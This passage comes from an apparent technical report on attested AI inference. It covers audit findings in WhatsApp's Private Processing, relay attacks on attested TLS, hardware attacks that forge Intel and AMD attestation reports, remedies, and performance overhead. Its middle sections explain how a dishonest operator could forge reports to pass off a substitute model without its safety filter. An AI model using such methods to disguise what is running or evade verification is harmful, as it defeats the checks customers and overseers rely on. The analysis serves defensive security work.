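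Dittmar and colleagues ran their tests from December 2025 to early March 2026. To check whether Apple had changed the model during that time, they repeated some of their earlier questions. They got the same results and concluded that the model was the same. Like the output tests described earlier, this check could easily miss an 8-bit copy of the model. When the team used the prompting method from Apple's 2024 tests, the PCC model scored lower on MMLU than Apple had reported. They suspected that differences in the set-up were the cause, but couldn't rule out that Apple had benchmarked a slightly different model.

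PCC's usage limits constrain larger output tests. One long-lived token allowed about 1,000 requests a day, just enough for one AgentProv audit, but the team was once blocked for one to two months after only 400 consecutive requests in a day. The team collected tokens from several devices to finish its benchmarks.

Apple could log a hash of every model with little effort, which would let users see when a model changed without Apple revealing the weights.

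Even a perfect log would leave the purchasing agent relying on the supplier's word that PCC had written the offer. Suppose the supplier's agent runs on a Mac and gets its answers from PCC. The Mac checks the node, but the purchasing agent receives only the finished offer. The supplier controls the Mac and can change its software, as Dittmar and colleagues did when they switched off a Mac's system protections to send their own prompts.

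## Errors in checking attestation: WhatsApp's Private Processing and attested TLS

An Apple device sends readable data only to servers whose software is in the public log. A rule like this protects users only if the program enforcing it checks the right things, and a missing check is easy to overlook because honest servers pass with or without it. Auditors found several missing checks in a similar service, WhatsApp's Private Processing, before it launched.

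WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so its owner, Meta, can't read them. To get an AI summary of a long chat, a user has to send the messages to a model. Private Processing runs that model in confidential virtual machines with AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The user's phone connects to one virtual machine, the orchestrator, and checks its attestation. The orchestrator checks the attestation of two more, one that writes the summary and one that screens it. As in Apple's service, an outside relay hides the user's IP address and anonymous tokens hide the account. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, signs the measurement of each release and keeps the public log.

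### What the auditors found

Six consultants from Trail of Bits examined the system in February 2025. Their report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), lists 28 problems: eight of high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, Meta fixed 16 of them before launch and partly fixed four, including two of high severity. It did not fix the other eight, which were minor.

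A virtual machine can receive inputs from its host that the processor doesn't measure. Meta's virtual machine read settings from a disk that the host supplied, and one of those settings could make the system load an extra program. That program could have copied every message, and the phone would still have accepted the machine because its measurement matched the approved one. Meta now accepts only a fixed list of settings, with values of up to 50 characters and no unusual symbols.

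The host also supplies tables that describe the machine's hardware. False tables could have given a fake device access to protected memory, and the measurement would again have looked right. This time Meta changed the start-up program to compare the tables with an expected hash, which the launch measurement covers. Settings that differ from machine to machine have no single expected hash to publish, so the software can't check them this way and has to treat them as potentially hostile.

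AMD closes security holes by updating its chips' firmware, so WhatsApp required a minimum firmware version. But it read the version from a field in the attestation report that the firmware itself fills in. An attacker who had taken over old firmware could have reported a current version, and the phone would have accepted firmware with known holes. AMD's certificate for the chip's signing key also states the version. Old firmware can't change the certificate or obtain the signing key of a newer version, so WhatsApp now checks that the versions in the report and the certificate match.

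WhatsApp's attestation reports contained neither a nonce nor a timestamp, so phones could not check that a report was recent. An attacker who once extracted a report and its matching key from a virtual machine could have used them indefinitely to impersonate a protected server from an ordinary computer. Meta now includes in the report a random number that the phone sends at the start of every connection.

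Log entries had a similar problem because they never expired. Someone at Meta could have redeployed an old release with a known flaw, and phones would have accepted it. Entries for virtual machine images now expire after three weeks.

The other four findings of high severity were these:

| What nobody checked | What a user would wrongly have believed | Meta's repair |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the chip that signed the report belongs to Meta | The server is one of Meta's own machines | Partial. Meta logs a hash of each chip's certificate, but outsiders can't confirm that the chips are sound |
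| Which log contains the release | Researchers are watching this log, when it might be an unmonitored test log | WhatsApp accepts entries only from trusted logs |
| Whether the GPU is genuine and in its protected mode | The GPU protects the messages too | The virtual machine checks the GPU's report before it starts the service |
| Whether the software matches source code that someone has reviewed | Reviewers would probably find a hidden function | Partial. Meta builds the software automatically from recorded sources, but outsiders can't reproduce the result |

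### Checks on the model's own files

Meta also logs hashes of the model's weights and the system prompts, which Apple and Google haven't clearly committed to doing. Each virtual machine checks its copies against the logged hashes when it starts. Only reviewers who have signed a confidentiality agreement can see the files themselves.

To test this comparison, the auditors altered one of the files. The check failed and printed an error, but the main service started anyway, and a user couldn't have noticed. The model-signing tool described earlier had a similar bug, reporting success after a failed verification. Hess and colleagues rated the Private Processing bug low severity, and Meta fixed it. But it may be the most serious finding in the report for someone who wants to know which model wrote an answer, because a server could have run unlogged weights or prompts while its attestation looked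 normal.

Another weakness remains. Meta hashes each file in a folder, puts the hashes in the order of the file names, and hashes the result, but leaves out the names themselves. The auditors give the example of a folder with one prompt for long conversations and one for short ones:

| | File name | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Logged folder | summarize_long_conversations | Long prompt |
| | summarize_short_conversations | Short prompt |
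| Renamed folder | ignored | Long prompt |
| | summarize_long_conversations | Short prompt |

Both folders have the same hash, but the second would make the server use the short prompt for long conversations. The OpenSSF signing format avoids this because its manifest lists each file's path next to its hash. Meta replied that these files can't contain code that runs on the server, and that its internal reviews make such an attack less feasible. The first point addresses the theft of messages, but not which prompt the server used.

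Cloudflare's log was also weaker than the hash tree described in the previous section. Nothing linked one signed version of the log to the next, so Cloudflare and Meta could have rewritten its history together. Meta replied that this would take two companies, and that future versions would require less trust in any one outside party.

Trail of Bits says many of the errors would have shown up in negative testing, giving a system bad inputs to see whether it rejects them. Jin and colleagues tested their guardrail system this way, but altered only things the system was designed to check. In WhatsApp's case, a tester would also have had to alter the settings disk and the hardware tables, which no measurement covered.

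### Why a report has to belong to the connection

A report can pass every check, including the nonce check, and still come from the wrong machine. In a relay attack, like the one in the section on encrypted weights, an altered server forwards the nonce to an approved server and returns that server's genuine report.

The purchasing agent therefore needs evidence that the machine described in the report is the one at the other end of its encrypted connection. Most internet connections use Transport Layer Security (TLS), which begins with a handshake. The two sides exchange numbers to agree on a secret (the Diffie-Hellman exchange mentioned earlier), and the server signs the handshake with its private key. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, which includes a field that the server can fill with data of its choice. The security of the connection depends on what the server puts in that field.

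In a toy version of the exchange, each side picks a secret number, raises 5 to that power, divides by 97 and sends the remainder. The purchasing agent picks 6 and sends 8, and the approved server picks 7 and sends 40. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and divides by 97 again, and both get a remainder of 12.

Now the altered server sits between them. It picks 10 and sends 53 to both sides.

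| | Purchasing agent's result | Approved server's result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | 12 | 12 |
| Altered server in between | 33 | 3 |

The altered server passes a nonce through unchanged, so both sides see the same nonce, but their shared secrets differ. If the approved server's report covers a value derived from the secret it computed, the purchasing agent will find a value based on 3 where it expects one based on 33, and can end the connection.

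Many designs instead put the server's public key in the report. This works as long as the private key stays secret, because an altered server would need it to sign the handshake.

### The formal analysis

To find out which designs resist a relay, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. They asked whether the following holds for every report $e$:

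$$\text{Client}(e,x)\ \wedge\ \text{Server}(e,y)\ \Rightarrow\ x=y$$

Here the client accepts report $e$ on a connection with secret $x$, and the server issues $e$ on a connection with secret $y$. In the toy example, $x$ is 33 and $y$ is 3, so the property fails.

They checked the property for three secrets: the result of the Diffie-Hellman exchange, the key that encrypts the client's part of the handshake, and the key that encrypts the client's data afterwards. The data key matters most because it protects what the client wants to keep private. A report bound to it is also bound to the other two.

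The team modelled seven ways of filling the data field. Four use a single value: the random number the client sends in TLS, a separate nonce for the attestation, a value TLS computes from the client's first message, or the server's public key. The other three combine the attestation nonce with the public key, with the value from the first message, or with both. All seven allowed relay attacks. None includes anything derived from the secret the client and server share.

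The paper passed peer review for ESORICS, a European security conference. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) report in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that several IETF participants independently reproduced the results, some with their own models.

The team proposed a repair that changes one of the handshake's messages and binds the report to the handshake key. The repair can't bind the report to the data key, probably because of the message order. TLS derives the data key from the whole handshake up to the server's last message, including the part that carries the report, so the report would have to contain a value that depends on the report itself.

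### CVE-2026-33697 and the conditions it needs

Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system for AI, combined the attestation nonce with the server's public key. In March 2026 its weakness entered the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10, though Cocos AI's own advisory rated it 7.8. According to *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the flaw affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel processors. A complete redesign in version 0.7.0 did not remove it.

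An attacker must first extract the server's private TLS key. According to NVD, an attacker could do this through physical access to the server or through side channels, such as timing, that reveal secrets indirectly. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) accordingly records a severity rating that classifies the attack as local and highly complex.

This condition makes the flaw less serious than its score suggests when the attacker is a stranger on the internet. It protects the purchasing agent less, because the supplier or its hosting company has physical access to the server. A stolen key would also work for more than one connection if the server kept using it. The altered server could get a fresh report from the approved server for each new client and read everything the client sent. The nonce wouldn't prevent this, because the approved server would include it in a genuine report.

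Sardar and colleagues compare the score with lower scores for attacks on the chips, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison seems unreliable because AMD and Intel rated some of the chip attacks themselves, and an attacker might get the TLS key by attacking the chip.

### How the developers responded

The researchers first reported the problem in October 2025. Cocos AI's developers acknowledged it to them in December and publicly in February 2026, with a plan for short-, medium- and long-term repairs. The problem was still unpatched when the catalogue entry appeared in March. NVD listed partial measures, such as updating firmware, tightening attestation policies and having both sides authenticate with certificates from an outside authority.

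More errors became public in August. Cocos AI could accept an AMD report whose data field was empty or missing, which defeats any binding, however well designed. Its developers rated the flaw's severity at 9.1. Edgeless Systems published an advisory, rated 7.4, about relay attacks on its Contrast software, and then a more severe one about policies that failed to detect some substituted software images. Privasys, another developer of attested software, published several advisories in early September and switched to performing attestation after the handshake.

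Meta's case is less clear. Sardar (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, says that Meta's design binds the report only to the client's TLS nonce, so a relay wouldn't need a stolen key. But Hess and colleagues describe reports that already contained a hash of the server's public key before Meta added the nonce. If they are right, a relay would need a stolen key here too. By September, Sardar and colleagues had grouped Meta's updated specification with Cocos AI's design and maintained that it and Contrast were still vulnerable. Their list of acknowledgements includes none from Meta, which doesn't seem to have replied publicly.

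Sardar also points out that the Trail of Bits audit missed the relay attacks and used no formal methods. But formal analysis wouldn't necessarily have found the other errors, such as the unmeasured settings disk, because a model of the handshake doesn't cover the disk.

### During the handshake or after it

The IETF set up a working group called SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) to standardise attested TLS. Under its charter, the group may add extensions to TLS but may not change the protocol's existing messages or the way it derives keys. The extension must also allow fresh evidence for each connection, and the charter calls for formal analysis alongside the design.

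*Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS)* (Reddy, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) proposes attesting during the handshake, so that the client can reject a server before the connection opens. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes attesting afterwards, over the connection that TLS has set up. By then both sides have the data key, so the evidence can depend on it. The two sides of the dispute overlap, since Reddy, Mihalcea, Fossati and Sheffer co-wrote both drafts, but Sardar, who leads the criticism of the handshake approach, co-wrote only the second.

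The minutes of the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* in March 2026 show that some participants questioned the assumption of a stolen key. Mihalcea asked why the analysis considered only a leak of the TLS key, when a different key might leak instead. Sardar answered that this was where the attack lies, and that a key can also leak briefly or during installation. Hannes Tschofenig suggested that the group write down what it assumes attackers can do. That would help, because much of the disagreement is about whether a protocol should still protect the client after the TLS key has leaked.

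The handshake draft includes a record of the exchanged messages in the report. According to the draft, this prevents someone from reusing an old report. Sardar and colleagues reply that a live relay remains possible because the record contains no shared secret. They also argue that long connections need repeated attestation anyway, so a system that has to attest after the handshake gains little from also doing it during the handshake. The draft has since added attestation after the handshake for long connections.

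Attesting later also has problems. According to another set of the group's minutes, IETF's *SEAT*, an interface that works without applications noticing still depended on details that weren't well defined. In March, Jonathan Hoyland pointed out that when a server attests twice on one connection, the protocol doesn't guarantee that both reports come from the same device. Sardar thought that measurements taken while the software runs could solve this problem, but his team hadn't finished its formal analysis of the method.

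Trail of Bits, which has no competing draft of its own, recommends tying the attestation report to a value derived from the whole handshake, and gives the exported-authenticators draft as an example. This lends some independent support to attesting after the handshake.

The group decided to agree on use cases before choosing a protocol. It has adopted *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, July 2026) as a working document. As of September 2026, the handshake draft (version 06) and the exported-authenticators draft (version 03) were still proposals from individuals, and the group had adopted neither. An older handshake draft, which Sardar's team had also found vulnerable, was withdrawn by its authors in July.

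The purchasing agent doesn't have to wait for a standard. It could open the connection, ask for a report that covers a value derived from that connection's secrets, and have ordinary code hold back the order volumes until the report passes. But the supplier's server would have to support the same method, and the two companies would have to agree on it privately.

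## Dependence on chip makers: the hardware attacks of 2025 and 2026

A report can be false even when it is fresh and belongs to the right connection. The purchasing agent also depends on the chip maker to keep the signing key from the supplier and to stop anyone from changing the measurements before the chip signs them. In 2025 and 2026, researchers extracted a signing key from an up-to-date Intel server and got Intel and AMD processors to sign false measurements.

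### From the maker's root key to one report

An Intel TDX report comes with a series of certificates, which Sardar (2024) lists in order. From the top, the chain works like this:

1. Intel's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which Intel also holds.
2. The intermediate key signs a certificate for the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) of one particular processor.
3. On the server, a small Intel program in an enclave uses the PCK to certify an attestation key.
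4. The attestation key signs the report.

Intel makes the first two signatures itself, but the other two happen on the server, which the supplier may own.

The other makers' chains follow the same pattern, with differences in who does the checking.

| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | NVIDIA H100 | AWS Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key that signs the report | Attestation key, certified by the processor's PCK | Key that the chip derives from its own secret and its firmware version | Attestation key, certified by the GPU's identity key | Key that AWS certifies |
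| Who holds the root key and can revoke certificates | Intel | AMD | NVIDIA | AWS |
| Who checks reports | Anyone with Intel's software, or Intel's online service | Anyone, or a cloud company's service | NVIDIA's service, or local software with NVIDIA's reference values | Anyone with AWS's root certificate |

AWS both makes and operates Nitro. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, calls Nitro the cleanest model of the three large clouds because a single chain of signatures leads to AWS. But the engineer doesn't count Nitro as a hardware TEE, since Nitro lacks memory encryption, and says it wouldn't help against an AWS insider with physical access. The proof-of-guardrail and Attestable Audits prototypes both ran on Nitro, so their results depend on AWS alone.

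Whoever holds a root key can forge reports without attacking any chip, by certifying a key that never belonged to a chip. Apple could do this for its own nodes. NVIDIA destroys its copies of each GPU's identity key, but that doesn't prevent this kind of forgery. A chip maker could also revoke an honest supplier's certificate, and customers would then reject that supplier's reports.

A government might compel a maker to do either. The Ritual engineer points to national security letters, which are US government demands for records that forbid the recipient to tell its customer. The government issued over 11,000 of them in 2023. The engineer suggests, but calls it speculative, that such a letter could force Intel or AMD to hand over the keys of individual processors, which the engineer says they "almost certainly" keep. These letters mostly cover customer and billing records, so a demand for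 signing keys would probably need a different kind of order.

Makers can also weaken the chain by mistake. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD used an insecure hash to check signatures on microcode (low-level instructions inside the processor), so an attacker could load malicious microcode under SEV-SNP.

Revocation is a weak defence against a stolen key because someone has to notice the theft first, and a supplier that extracted the key from its own server would be unlikely to report it.

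### What the attacks achieved

Several of the attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module and can observe or interfere with the encrypted traffic. DDR5 is the generation of server memory that followed DDR4.

| Attack | Target | Access needed | Cost of parts | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical | Under $1,000 | Forged Intel SGX reports |
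| Battering RAM (autumn 2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical | Under $50 | False AMD reports |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Forged Intel reports, and a pass in NVIDIA's GPU check |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | None | False AMD reports |
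| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | One brief visit, plus control of the host's software | $159 | False Intel TDX reports |
| Mior (November 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor and the BIOS | A device such as a graphics card | False AMD reports |

(The hypervisor is the software that runs a server's virtual machines, and the BIOS is the firmware that starts the server.)

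*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, did the most damage to attestation. The team extracted the PCK from an Intel machine that Intel's check rated fully up to date, which let them sign a report for any software on any computer. According to the Ritual engineer, one of their forged reports contained nonsensical measurements and still verified at Intel's highest trust level. The team also passed off an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They then ran a chatbot interface that passed NVIDIA's attestation without any TEE protecting it.

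On AMD's newest processors, the team extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. This attack breaks the machine's privacy, but the team doesn't describe extracting the key that signs AMD's reports.

The attack works because these processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same value in the same place always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore see when a value recurs without decrypting it. Earlier work had put the cost of observing memory this way at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues did it for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment. The Ritual engineer says the attack takes about 15 minutes, while a news report quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) gives a time of three minutes.

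WireTap had done something similar to SGX a month earlier, in under 45 minutes. Battering RAM is even cheaper and can change memory as well as read it. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, describes how the attack gave an attacker access to protected SGX memory and falsified AMD's attestation.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits a different gap, which is that the processor can check that data in memory is encrypted but not that it is the latest version. The researchers built a device that drops some writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. On Intel TDX, they gave their own virtual machine the launch measurement of a legitimate one, and the processor signed that measurement. The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding labour and development.

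The false report also worked in TDX's optional mode with stronger integrity checks. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the team demonstrated two other results only in the default mode: reading a victim's memory and switching a victim's machine into debug mode. On AMD, DDRop interferes with protected machines, but the researchers claim forged attestation only for TDX.

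Two of the attacks on AMD need no physical access to the server. The Tom's Hardware article *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that Fabricked, an attack by researchers at ETH Zurich, let a malicious host read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. *Mior* (2026), from the same university, describes an attack with similar results that uses a separate flaw, which leaves important memory protections off when the server starts.

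The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team read and changed a confidential virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, a malicious machine's reports described a harmless image. Both tests used a single AMD EPYC 9135 processor with a BIOS the team had modified. The team thinks two older generations may also be vulnerable but couldn't test them.

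### The makers' replies

Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail as they had to WireTap and Battering RAM. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, both said that attacks requiring physical access are outside their products' threat model, the list of attacks a product is meant to withstand. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it plans no mitigations. Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory. Intel also can't sensibly revoke every vulnerable chip, because that would disable TDX on all current servers.

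Chip makers sometimes fix attacks they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access. AMD calls it out of scope but fixed it as an extra precaution. Whether a physical attack gets fixed seems to depend partly on whether firmware can fix it.

Researchers object that the operator is the party these products are supposed to guard against. Schneier says physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". De Meulemeester and colleagues note that their device could be installed by a data centre's own technicians. Someone could also plant it while the server is being delivered, or a government could demand access.

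Chuang and colleagues describe the disagreement as a gap between design and use. The makers designed server TEEs for data centres and left physical security to the operator, while many customers use them so that they don't have to trust the operator. The makers' position matches their technical documents. But a customer who has heard only that confidential computing keeps data safe from the cloud provider could easily miss the exception for physical attacks, which matters a lot when the operator is also the supplier.

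Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple, rejects the goal of removing the host from the trusted parties. In a passage quoted by the Ritual engineer, she calls it a bad idea because no security layer has ever been completely secure. She sees the purpose of confidential computing as making it too expensive to force a company to disclose customers' data.

Mior falls inside AMD's threat model, because AMD tells customers not to trust the BIOS or the hypervisor. AMD lists a firmware fix dated 12 August 2026. As of mid-November, it planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December. Server makers must then build BIOS updates from it, and operators must install them, so many servers were probably still exposed in early December.

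Customers can enforce some updates themselves. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, a bulletin about an earlier flaw, lists the minimum firmware value that an attestation report should show for each processor type. If AMD publishes such a value for Mior, the purchasing agent could reject servers that report an older version.

Whoever sets the attestation requirements would have to revise them often. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities in November, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software, and that some fixes were still pending.

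### A valid report for the wrong model

Suppose the supplier owns an Intel server and has extracted its key. It now runs a small model without the safety filter on an ordinary computer, and writes its own attestation reports. The purchasing agent does every check described so far:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Signature and certificates | Pass, because the certificates belong to a genuine processor |
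| Nonce | Pass, because the supplier signs whatever nonce it receives |
| Link to the connection | Pass, because the supplier fills in the data field itself |
| Measurements against a manifest or public log | Pass, because the supplier copies the approved values |
| GPU's report | Pass, if the supplier can borrow a genuine report from another machine |
| Statistical test of the answers | May fail, if the small model's answers differ enough |

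Output tests miss some problems, but they are still useful when a supplier offers hardware evidence, because only the last check examines the model's answers.

The same forgery would fool a key service into sending the supplier the key to a licensed model, and the supplier could then keep an unencrypted copy permanently. A customer would also credit the small model with any test score linked to the approved model's hash.

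DDRop and Mior give a dishonest supplier less freedom than attacks that steal the signing key. In these two attacks, the supplier never learns the key, so every false report has to come from the attacked server. With a stolen key, a single server can imitate any number of others. A customer who accepts reports from every genuine Intel processor therefore depends on the security of the least protected one.

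A supplier that rents a virtual machine from a large cloud company can't open the server or change its BIOS, so it couldn't carry out these attacks there. But it could use its own server to forge a report and claim that the report came from the cloud, since a standard TDX report doesn't reveal where the processor is.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Main cost | Whom the customer also has to trust | Availability |
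|---|---|---|---|
| Memory encryption with freshness | New processors, extra memory and slower access | Nobody | Not in the server processors attacked |
| Open hardware | Years of research | The factory and the people who inspect the chips | Early research |
| Reports from two makers | A second root of trust in each server | The second maker, but neither can forge both reports alone | Announced for Apple's service in Google's data centres |
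| Operator's signature showing which data centre holds the chip | Operators have to keep track of their processors | The operator | Built into Azure and AWS |
| Registry of inspected processors | Someone has to check every machine | The inspectors | Small and early |

Better memory encryption would remove the weaknesses behind TEE.fail and DDRop. If the encryption included a counter that changes with every write, equal values would no longer produce equal ciphertexts, and the processor could recognise old data. But the processor would also have to protect the counters, for instance with a tree like the hash trees described earlier.

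Chuang and colleagues say that Intel's older design for PCs supported up to 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. If each 64-byte block in the tree covers eight blocks below it, and the top block stays inside the processor, a tree for that much memory has eight levels, so one read could require up to seven more. Under the same assumptions, a terabyte needs 12 levels and up to 11 extra reads, although a cache would avoid many of them. The tree takes up a seventh as much space as the data, which is roughly 150 gigabytes for a terabyte. The makers gave up this protection to support larger memories, and a future design that restored it would need at least some of the extra reads and memory. The protection probably wouldn't stop Mior, which doesn't depend on tampering with the memory modules.

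Open hardware would reduce the dependence on Intel and AMD. The Ritual engineer describes the Trustless TEE Initiative, which aims for chips that have public designs and that outsiders can inspect without destroying. In one project, the chip would regenerate its signing key from tiny physical variations in its silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. That project alone is planned to take four years.

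Reports from two makers help only if an attacker has to break both chips separately. A TDX server with an NVIDIA GPU produces reports from two makers, but the customer usually relies on the processor's report to know that the GPU belongs to the same server. This is why TEE.fail could get past both. Apple has a stricter rule, which requires two independent roots for sensitive components.

A customer could also send the same question to two operators and compare the answers. The Ritual engineer points out that this makes a wrong result easier to detect but a leak more likely, because each operator holds the customer's data. If each operator had the same 5% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be 9.75%.

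Proof of location is the most practical remedy for now. Microsoft's certificates show that a virtual machine runs in Azure, and only AWS can issue a Nitro report. At the time of the Ritual post, Google didn't sign an equivalent statement for ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP machines. Google publishes its firmware, so the post's author could run it at home and get a TDX report that appeared to come from Google.

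Intel has specified a general solution called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs the identifier of each processor it controls. A factory reset changes the identifier and makes old endorsements useless, which helps after a key has leaked. Intel hadn't released the tools when the post appeared, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD. A supplier could endorse its own server, so the purchasing agent should accept only operators it has independent reason to trust.

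Proof of Cloud, a joint project of several companies, sends people to confirm that a particular provider controls a particular processor. This works even if the operator won't sign anything, but it is slow, and the project's promised public registry can't yet be searched. Since TEE.fail, some networks that anyone may join have adopted such lists of approved processors.

One reader of the post asked whether this amounted to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author answered that those companies can provide the physical protection the chips lack, but conceded that this doesn't help against a government with power over them. That limitation matters more for privacy than for identifying a model. An interposer attack in a large data centre would have to get past guards and biometric locks and would probably involve several people. A cloud company has little reason to take that risk to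 help one customer pass off a cheaper model, so the purchasing agent is safer if the supplier rents its server from such a company instead of owning it.

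## The measured overhead and price of attested inference

A confidential GPU machine produces fewer tokens per second than an ordinary one and may also cost a supplier more per hour to rent. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown in 2025 by running Llama 3 8B on one H100 with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models.

| Measure | Simultaneous requests | Ordinary | In the TEE | Change |
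|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
| Delay before the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |
| Tokens per second, all requests | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% fewer |
| Tokens per second, all requests | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% fewer |

Providers charge by the token and serve many customers at once, so the team considers the 3% loss the most relevant figure. But it may be too low. Going from one request to 64 raised throughput only about eightfold. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, a paper by Confidential AI, reports 11,137 tokens per second for a model of the same size at 64 requests on one B200 without confidential mode. A B200 is faster than an H100, but not eleven times faster, so something other than the GPU was probably holding the H100 server back. Encryption slows a server little when it is already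 waiting on something else.

### Where the time goes

In confidential mode, a GPU computes at almost full speed. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that a B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. Encrypting the processor's memory, as Intel's TDX does, slows inference more. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that TDX reduced throughput by 5.5% to 10.7% when Llama 2 ran on Intel processors without a GPU, though part of that loss came from using a virtual machine at all. Memory encryption matters less when a GPU does the arithmetic, and most of the delay then arises on the links that carry data to and from the GPU.

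| Operation | Ordinary | Confidential | When it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying data from processor to GPU (B300) | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s | Loading the weights |
| Sending the GPU one command (B200) | 3.5 µs | 15.7 µs | Every token |
| Short message between two GPUs (B200) | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | Every token, if the model is split across GPUs |

In one of Confidential AI's tests, vLLM sent about 185 commands for each step, in which the model generates one token for every request. The extra 12 microseconds per command added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5, and throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second.

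A larger model or more simultaneous requests make each step longer without adding many commands. The same 2.3 milliseconds of overhead would slow a 22-millisecond step by only 10%. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) found that on one H200, Llama 3.1 8B lost 8% of its throughput and Llama 3.3 70B lost only 1%.

Software can also send fewer commands. NVIDIA's CUDA graphs record a sequence of operations once and replay it with a single command. In a synthetic test by Confidential AI, the TEE made each step 2.41 times as long without graphs and 1.04 times as long with all operations in one graph.

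Confidential mode also makes the GPU wait. Normally, the GPU sends back each token while the processor prepares the next step. In confidential mode, this small copy blocks the program that requested it, and the GPU sits idle. This idle time reduced Qwen3-8B's throughput by 34% to 39% on one B200 running SGLang, another serving program. Confidential AI moved the copy to a separate thread and reports losses of around 1% or less in most tests. Those tests used a 72-billion-parameter model, on which the delay would have had a smaller effect anyway, but the same change also cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds in another test, about the same as without confidential mode.

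When a model is too large for one GPU, it runs on several, which exchange partial results many times per token. Blackwell GPUs (the B200 and B300) encrypt this traffic, but the older Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) don't. Verma and Drean measured a similar fixed delay per exchange on both, 10 to 15 microseconds on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper, so encryption can't be the main cause. Blackwell's confidential mode also stops the switch between the GPUs from adding up their results, which leaves more work for the GPUs.

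More requests create more of this traffic, so they don't hide its overhead. On eight B200s running MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, Confidential AI measured no performance loss at up to eight requests and about 5% at 64 or more.

### Starting the server

The server has to load the model's weights over the slow link before it can serve anyone. GPT-OSS-120B's weights are 59 gibibytes, and vLLM's standard loader took 287 seconds to load them on Yin and Wang's B300. Copying them at 11.3 GB/s would take under six seconds, so most of the delay came from the software. A loader that opened several encrypted channels in advance took 8.4 seconds. Yin and Wang compared the loaders only in confidential mode, so these figures don't show how much of the 287 seconds was due to confidential mode.

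A server that attests its weights also has to hash them. PAL\*M spent most of 28 seconds hashing about 15 gigabytes, and at that rate GPT-OSS-120B would take about two minutes. Decrypting the weights should be quicker, since a single processor core can decrypt almost 14 gigabytes per second. These delays hardly matter for a server that runs for weeks, but they matter for a supplier that starts extra servers whenever demand rises.

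The attestation call adds little delay. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, it typically happens once at start-up and doesn't slow individual requests. If a customer wants every answer signed, each answer needs its own call, which took about a tenth of a second in the guardrail experiment.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

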